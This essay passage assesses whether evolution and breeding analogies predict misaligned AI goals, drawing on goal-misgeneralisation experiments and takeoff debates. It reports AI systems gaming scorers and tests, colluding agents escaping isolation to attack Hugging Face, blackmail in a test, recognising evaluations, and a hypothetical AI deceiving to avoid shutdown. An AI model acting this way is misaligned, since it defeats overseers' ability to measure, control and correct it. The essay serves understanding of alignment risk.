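Language models have an advantage that our ancestors lacked, because they learn abstract concepts in pretraining, before developers try to give them particular goals. A current model can define inclusive fitness and describe what a helpful and honest assistant would do, so fine-tuning can connect behaviour to a concept the model already has. But a model can represent what developers want without adopting it as a goal. For example, a base model can write convincingly as a swindler who understands honesty and still deceives people.

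Developers can also give much more detailed feedback than natural selection does. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares fitness to a sparse reward. An animal's number of offspring doesn't specify which desires it should have, so animals evolved whatever drives happened to work. Pretraining checks a model's predictions against billions of examples, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. The optimist argues that the simplest program that predicts text well may be a text predictor with no further aim.

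The pessimist answers that after pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour for looking good to them. The optimist replies that developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the base model's behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence, so reinforcement learning only steers abilities that came from imitating people. This defence works better for light fine-tuning than for long training on difficult tasks, where the reward may be a single number after hours of work and developers want the model to find methods that no person has used.

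Adjusting every weight also doesn't solve the problem in the sweetness example. If two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, they give the same loss, so the training data doesn't favour the intended one. Which goal the model learns then depends on which is simpler for the network or closer to what it learned in pretraining. As another reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observed, this problem is not specific to evolution. A low loss shows that a model did well in training, but not how, so nobody can be confident about what it will do in new situations without studying it further.

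So the objection to the third premise succeeds against one explanation of why humans don't pursue fitness, which is that a genome can't express such a goal. It doesn't succeed against the other, which is that ancestral conditions never separated fitness from its proxies. Developers can reduce the same problem in AI training by varying the data, but they can't know whether they have removed it.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

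Dog breeding may be a closer match for AI training than natural selection is, because breeders choose what to select for and can check whether they are getting it. They want a dog that behaves well around people, and care little about how many descendants it could leave in the wild. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and a dog that attacks a person is usually killed or at least kept from breeding. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but mostly because breeders wanted them to be.

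Breeding is in one way a better analogy for AI training than upbringing is, because breeders and AI developers can both decide what to reward. Parents can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, so they have to work against the pleasure she may get from teasing her brother.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would still be roughly loyal when they became smarter than us. The pessimist cites cases where selection produced unintended behaviour. Insects selected for small populations ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop produced aggressive hens, because a hen can outperform her neighbours by bullying them. The optimist blames careless breeders in both cases. A breeder could remove the advantage of bullying by selecting the coops that laid the most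 eggs in total, but she would first have to notice the bullying.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, think that breeding offers false comfort. Their 2026 *PNAS* paper, *Evolvable AI*, concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

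They argue that animal breeding has been safe because people selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape human control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says this could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, whereas thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control.

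Boudry, who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. His example is chess computers, which programmers have improved for decades. They now far outplay the best humans and are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

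The chess example is weaker than it looks because developers train general AI agents in skills that chess doesn't require, such as finding flaws in computer security and predicting what people will believe. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Readers of Boudry's later essay raised this incident as an objection to him. The models had no history of blind selection. The incident supports Müller and colleagues' point that useful abilities can also weaken control, though it doesn't show that the models wanted to survive or dominate.

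*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests it in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, it will fail badly about 100 times a day.

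Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That worked partly because a dog that passes a breeder's inspection and later bites someone does limited damage, and the breeder can learn from it. The same method is less safe for a system whose first serious failure could be very harmful, or that can recognise when it is being tested.

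The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published its weights, and Müller and colleagues compare the result to an ecology. A company may select for obedience, a social media platform may later select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for the ability to attack computers. Boudry compares this to the history of dogs, which many owners bred for different purposes without a central plan. He accepts that such AI systems could do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributes the harm to what people want rather than to blind evolution. This distinction matters for the argument about unintended goals, because a model that a criminal trains to steal has the goal its trainer intended.

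In an ecosystem scenario, the third premise would be almost literally true, because nobody's intentions would determine which systems spread. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts at control would make matters worse by favouring the systems that resist them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 of a self-replicating program has a trait that gives it a 50% chance of surviving each attempt at removal, while the others have a 1% chance. After one attempt, about 5% of the surviving copies have the trait. If the survivors multiply and defenders try again, that share rises to about 71%.

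Researchers have already built small ecosystems of this kind. In Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone designing them. Müller and colleagues think current AI research is moving closer to this. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Boudry objects, correctly in the case of that system, that this is still breeding because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents succeed. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting security flaws, and that such copying could allow a move from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

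### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no observation could disprove. Barnett's group expects a theory about deep learning to make some predictions about present systems, even though no hostile superintelligence exists yet to provide evidence. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations that weren't in the training data, and rarely if ever find a model plotting to kill everyone.

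Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in their book's online supplement. They write that language models are noisy evidence because developers trained them to imitate people and then to act as friendly assistants. A model that has learned to produce claims of friendliness will produce them whether or not it has other aims. This partial answer is correct. If a friendly answer is 99% likely in both cases, it gives no reason to favor either.

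Barnett and colleagues respond that the same reasoning could make anyone look sinister. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office may be generous or planning to poison everyone, and the biscuits fit both theories. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems powerful enough to get away with harming people.

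The supplement also lists behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares call these signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list is better evidence that models have learned human drives. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", and it fits the evidence that fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining. It is less reassuring about safety because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences could also be a disaster.

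Barnett and colleagues are right that if bad behaviour counts as evidence for the argument, friendly behaviour must count as some evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they said in advance which results from current models would make them less worried. But this criticism applies mainly to the strong conclusion. Researchers can test the weaker claims behind it, for example by training a model on data in which the intended goal and a proxy always go together, then testing it on cases where they differ to see which one it pursues. They can also test whether more varied training fixes the problem or only hides it.

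Results like these should count for more than any comparison with evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using the analogy to estimating the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine from the fact that most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people. That fact is useful before a war begins, when there is little other evidence, but it hardly matters once people can count the casualties, even roughly.

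## What experiments on AI models show about learned goals

If the argument from inclusive fitness applies to AI, researchers should already be able to test its predictions. Models should learn proxies that work in training, and keep pursuing them even when they no longer lead to what the developers wanted. The gap between what models pursue and what developers wanted should also widen as models gain more options, just as people found new ways to satisfy a taste for sweetness once they could manufacture sweeteners.

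The breeding and upbringing comparisons predict milder problems. A dog from a gentle breed usually stays gentle in a new house, so by analogy a model's trained behaviour should mostly carry over to new situations. Developers should also be able to correct failures. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise a model when it misbehaves.

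Machine learning researchers can predict a good deal without any biology. A network tends to learn whichever feature predicts reward most easily. If two features always occur together in training, nothing makes the network learn the one its developers intended. So an experiment supports the fitness argument only if the argument predicted the result better than these machine learning principles would.

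Unwanted behaviour can also have several explanations. If a coding assistant deletes a test that its program fails, it may have learned a goal, such as getting a passing result by any available means. Its training may have used a faulty reward that gave full marks to programs with missing tests. Or a certain error message may trigger a habit of deleting tests, whether or not this produces a passing result. Researchers can look for a faulty reward by checking what behaviour was rewarded in training. They can distinguish a goal from a habit by preventing the model from deleting tests and seeing whether it finds another way to get a passing result.

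### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

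This is called goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it has the wrong goal. The reward wasn't faulty, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The agent also scored badly by that reward, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well by it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

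A little variety in the coin's position during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risky situation in terms of how often levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share afterwards. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. If following the proxy costs an agent C points on each distinguishing level, its average loss is

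αC in training and βC afterwards.

An agent that catches 55% of randomly placed coins by accident loses an average of about 4.5 of the 10 points on each distinguishing level. When these levels make up 2% of training (α = 0.02), the average loss is about 0.09 points per training level. That is less than 1% of the available reward, but it was enough to change what the agent learned. When α = 0, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

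Varied training doesn't always correct a learned goal so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about colour than shape.

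The closest match to the taste for sugar came from a game in which an agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

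It is debatable whether these agents had goals, and the CoinRun agent's tendency to keep moving right is somewhere between a goal and a habit. The agent could find its way through unfamiliar levels, which takes more than a memorised series of moves. But when the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent wasn't following its own estimates. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that their agents search internally for ways to achieve an objective, as Hubinger's mesa-optimizers do.

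Langosco and colleagues compare their results to human evolution. The comparison correctly suggests that an agent may learn a proxy, but it gives no reason to expect colour to matter more than shape, or randomly placed coins in 2% of levels to be enough. Those results depend on what the network learns easily and what its training data includes.

### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct answer. They then trained models on these questions with reinforcement learning. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

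On new questions with the answers shuffled, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy was 31% instead of 82%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. But the Llama model was bigger than some models that did well, so size alone didn't determine which models failed.

Many of the failing models could still do the mathematics. They worked out the right number but then chose A, in one case after explicitly rejecting A in the reasoning. A language model that graded the reasoning found this mismatch in about 66% of answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. A stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in only 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, and didn't require the letter to match the reasoning.

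The preference for A also spread to other subjects. One small Qwen model chose A on about 77% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues then gave it a moral choice between a harmful option and honest work. It picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. If the harmful option had always been A, the model would have looked malicious. Testing both orders showed that it had learned to choose by position, with no sign of a preference for harm.

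To see whether they could correct this, Mishra and colleagues trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered almost completely. Others improved on mathematics but kept choosing A elsewhere. Two versions of the small Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. This is a reason for caution about the breeding comparison, because a correction can work on the task developers check and leave the problem in place on others.

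The result fits the fitness argument in one respect, since a proxy diverged from the intended goal and then spread. But researchers could also have predicted this from ordinary machine learning. They already knew that language models tend to favour certain answer positions, and this training rewarded one position every time.

### Models that seek a score

More capable models have behaved in ways that are harder to dismiss as habit. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

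| How METR counted attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

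The model cheated in different ways on different tasks, which looks more like pursuing a result than repeating a habit. But it could have learned this tendency from a faulty reward, if OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded programs that passed their tests by cheating. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment showed that such training can happen and can have wider effects. METR's measurements can't show whether it happened here, and METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

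The Hugging Face incident was much more serious. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. METR concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", so that the agents could fool it.

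As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents anticipated, so the agents were going to great lengths to satisfy a scorer that was partly their own prediction. This is stronger evidence of a learned goal than CoinRun, because the agents planned over several days and tried many methods when the first ones didn't seem to be enough.

However, the score for an agent's own task can't have been the whole goal. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Copies of one model are even more alike than siblings, so Hamilton's rule could explain this if training had favoured agents whose sacrifices helped their copies, but the investigation didn't cover training. A reader of Cotra's account suggested a simpler explanation, that the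 agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and cooperation and concealment were useful for that.

Greenblatt (2026), another investigator, reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. He also notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Earlier rewards may therefore have strengthened this kind of cooperation. The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The investigators also had AI agents read most of this reasoning, and those agents were often unreliable.

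Finding what caused the behaviour would help settle whether the agents learned a goal or whether a faulty reward reinforced a set of tactics. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs produced such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedy addresses the cause.

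The incident fits the prediction that proxies become more dangerous as agents gain more options. A single agent without a network connection could at most have cheated on its own task. But researchers have warned about agents that exploit faulty rewards since at least 2016, and from that work alone, someone could have predicted that capable agents given impossible tasks would attack the scoring system. Neither that work nor the fitness argument clearly predicted that hundreds of agents would help each other do it.

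### How well developers can correct failures

The best recent evidence that training can correct alignment failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. The agents read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on other models. They targeted ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Most of the work used small open models with about two to seven billion weights, and each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one processor.

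For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, has made a quarter of the possible improvement. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that improved most tests but left one unchanged scored zero.

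All ten failures became less common, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger and, nearly always, in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is what the breeding and upbringing comparisons predict. But training on just one test didn't generalise, much as training with the coin in one place didn't teach the CoinRun agent to look for coins.

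A method can make a problem less common and still leave most of it in place. In two of the runs on agreeing with false beliefs, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. The tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a method replaced a goal or only changed what the model did when it recognised a familiar kind of situation.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a more advanced model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method used only around 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had chosen this method using the same kind of audit that produced the score. The researchers also haven't tested whether any of these improvements last through long reinforcement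 learning on other tasks, where score-seeking may develop.

Some of the AI agents doing the research pursued high scores for their own sake. The study's monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result. None of the study's reported best methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to raise its score could be harder to catch.

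Recent risk ratings are also fairly reassuring. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the more capable Claude Fable 5 the same rating and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

These ratings don't measure what goals a model has. A model with bad goals poses little risk if it can't do much, and a well-behaved model can pose more risk than its predecessor if it is more capable, because its rare failures matter more. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, TheZvi argues that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the system card's thoroughness but finds some of its conclusions more confident than its methods justify.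 Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the ratings, so they are weaker evidence of successful correction than the experiments.

### Whether direct evidence replaces the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor evidence from actual models is so much better than a broad analogy to evolution that there is no longer any reason to use the analogy. In 2015, its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots later held intelligent conversations with little sign of goals. The Hugging Face agents show that this isn't true of all language models, but researchers learned that from studying the agents rather than animals.

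*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* favors a rival analogy but concedes that no comparison can replace studying actual models. It cites emergent misalignment as an example, since a few recent rewards don't usually change people's personalities so wildly.

For questions about current models, this argument is right. Experiments have shown which proxies models learn, how much variety in training prevents them, and how far corrections spread, while evolution offers no comparable detail. The main reply is that no experiment has covered the most important change, an AI system gaining far more power than it has now. A system that could disable its overseers or run its own industry would have many more ways than a chatbot to satisfy an odd goal without people's help.

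Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers on both sides. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job partly because he thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Amodei likewise expects problems to become more likely once AI systems are more powerful than people, because they will then be able to do many more things, including hide their actions.

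Researchers can't fully test this change in advance. They could give a model power gradually, but a model that planned to misbehave only once it was safe to do so would pass every early test. They could also simulate a situation in which the model has great power, but the model may realise it is fake. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

This problem applies mainly to models that plan ahead and hide their goals. The CoinRun agent did not hide its preference for the right-hand side, and researchers saw it as soon as they moved the coin. If future models learn similarly simple proxies, developers who increase the models' power gradually should find many of them while the damage is still limited. The case for learning from mistakes therefore depends on whether developers find and correct models' goals before the models start hiding them.

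METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, developers who train a model until it passes an audit can't assume they have changed its goals. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in their work on larger models by rejecting methods that made a model more likely to recognise tests.

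Cotra thinks the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgement based on the assumption that another jump of similar size would lead agents to seek lasting control of an AI company. But the incident shows agents using unexpected freedom in ways their developers didn't intend, so it is some evidence about how agents behave as they gain power.

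Evolution provides only one example of a learner that gained enormous power over its surroundings and used it partly to satisfy old drives in new ways. That example is a reason to worry about what powerful AI systems would do, but it can't show how often their goals would differ from what their developers intended. The worry doesn't depend on evolution, since machine learning researchers already expect systems to become less predictable as conditions differ more from their training. The breeding comparison has the same limitation. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* acknowledges that superintelligent dogs, however fond of people, might replace them with owners who gave dogs even more love and attention.

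## The argument that AI capability could jump as human capability did

Developers can learn from a model's failures only if the next model isn't suddenly far more capable. Human evolution gives some reason to fear that it might be. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, roughly 1% of the time since the first animals appeared. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, arranged in much the same way. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations and gone to the moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. The argument from this contrast has five steps:

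1. Humans and chimpanzees are close in evolutionary time, so fairly few genetic changes separate them.
2. They are very far apart in what they have achieved.
3. Therefore, a small change made by an outer process can produce a very large gain in capability.
4. AI training is also an outer process, and it could come across a change of this kind.
5. Therefore, AI capability may jump, and earlier systems may give little warning.

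The first step is fairly secure. If selection could have added only about 30 kilobytes of design information since the split, as the rough limit given earlier suggests, the difference can't consist of separate inherited skills for chemistry, law and engineering. The second step is harder to interpret. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, with little more than stone tools and fire. So part of the gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut comes from what humans accumulated later, with almost no change to the brain.

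### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how gradually AI will transform the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth to continue until a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

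Yudkowsky thinks Christiano confuses having most of a technology with having most of its effects. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aircraft weren't just aircraft that flew 80% more slowly. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world.

Yudkowsky attributes the gap to generality. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal's ancestors, including ours, faced selection for all of these. Selection shaped human brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also learn these fields. Selection works by adding a limited number of genes, so he concludes that some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. AI researchers might find a similar addition.

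This is a good argument that such changes are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely AI developers are to find one, or what their systems will already be able to do by then. Yudkowsky himself expected language models to follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, because gradient descent can learn many shallow patterns from very large datasets.

### The sharp left turn

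In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI system will begin to do well in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and that whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable will fail at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn.

He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept shutdown. It also answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to the real world, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown, using deception where that helps.

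Soares expects abilities to generalize further than alignment because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. An AI that miscalculates the load on a bridge will fail at the task, whatever its goal. Capable systems therefore tend towards similar methods, because the same facts and logic determine which methods work. No comparable pressure moves their goals towards what developers want, since an AI with the wrong goal can calculate the load just as well. A more capable AI is also more likely to notice that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

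His evidence from biology is that human desires still differed from inclusive fitness after people became able to reason about fitness. This half of the sharp left turn therefore depends on the argument about unintended goals and has the same weakness, because the human case can't show how much of a model's training would fail.

A reader of Soares's essay questioned whether accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of long-term goals have to arrive together. The two may have a common structure, yet one could arrive long before the other. Matter and energy are equivalent, but it would have been wrong to predict before the industrial revolution that people who could harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. If accurate thinking came first, developers might get expert help with science from systems that still accept correction.

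The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that humans overtook other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main reply is that evolution wasn't selecting for anything like human achievement. Ngo quotes this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Simple changes to its brain might have greatly improved these abilities, but selection didn't favor them. When these abilities began to matter for fitness, selection improved them quickly. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should make the simple improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise more steadily.

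Selection also acts mainly on individuals. An ancestor who taught others to make a better spear helped the whole group but may have gained little personally. A group with a rich culture could take over the world, but no generation of ancestors was selected for that outcome.

In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with his own education. Suppose he studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. He learns it much faster than a beginner would. His ability in algebra would stay flat for years and then jump, while his ability in physics would rise steadily. The jump happens because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before.

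Yudkowsky says Christiano is arguing from ignorance, because Christiano gives a reason why AI might follow a different curve from human evolution, then assumes the new curve will be smooth. Even if natural selection wasn't optimizing for generality, it still found a small change with very wide effects. But Yudkowsky accepts that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, so his example shows only that a jump is possible, not that one is likely.

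The dispute also depends on why chimpanzees lack a rich culture. Ngo considers three explanations and stresses that his probabilities for them are very rough. He gives 45% to selection never having directly favoured cultural skills in animals like chimpanzees, 40% to such skills not being very useful until an animal is already clever and sociable enough, and 15% to the skills being too complex for chimpanzee-like animals to evolve.

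The second explanation would help Yudkowsky. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the skill lasts for an average of

1 / (1 − f)

people in a row, counting the person who invented it.

| Chance of copying a skill correctly | Average number of people in the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Improving from 50% to 80% adds three people to the chain, while improving from 95% to 99% adds eighty. Memory and attention could therefore improve steadily for millions of years before culture suddenly became valuable. If so, the jump came from the way culture works, and it would have happened even if selection had favoured culture from the start.

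A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. The chain for each skill may lengthen abruptly, but these changes could come at different times, so the total number of skills in a culture could still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the calculation isn't conclusive, although he thinks accurate copying matters more when later skills build on earlier ones.

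Ngo also doubts that developers will always aim at the right thing. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, much of the field dismissed the approach, which later produced today's AI. An idea that researchers overlook for years can have a larger effect when they try it, because computers are more powerful by then. Developers also can't reward every ability directly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that more general abilities would follow. An ability that develops as a side effect of training for something else can improve abruptly, as Shah's algebra did.

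Christiano's reply is still persuasive for improvements that developers can easily notice. A simple change that made a coding assistant much more useful would be worth a lot of money, and many teams are looking for one. His reply is less persuasive for abilities that nobody measures, or that become useful only once a model has several other abilities.

### Learning that died with the learner

Pope accepts that human capability jumped suddenly, but explains it differently. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that animals already learned quickly, but nearly everything they learned was lost when they died. Human culture then let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so later generations had better material to learn from.

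His calculation assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

Evolution makes one update per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture. The figure is only illustrative, since it treats a momentary change in one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times faster.

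On this account, human capability jumped because an obstacle disappeared after brains had improved gradually, not because brains suddenly became much better at learning. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable obstacle, because developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete everything except one small adjustment.

Developers do often start each new model from random weights, which looks like the same waste. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each uses k times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

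1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + ... = 1 / (k − 1)

times as much as the new one. With k = 10, recovering every earlier calculation would add only 11%. With k = 3 it would add 50%. Neither is close to the factor of a billion that he thinks evolution left unused.

Researchers have also tried training methods with an outer search and an inner learner. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer search, and later work that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner part. He says that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner that took no account of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

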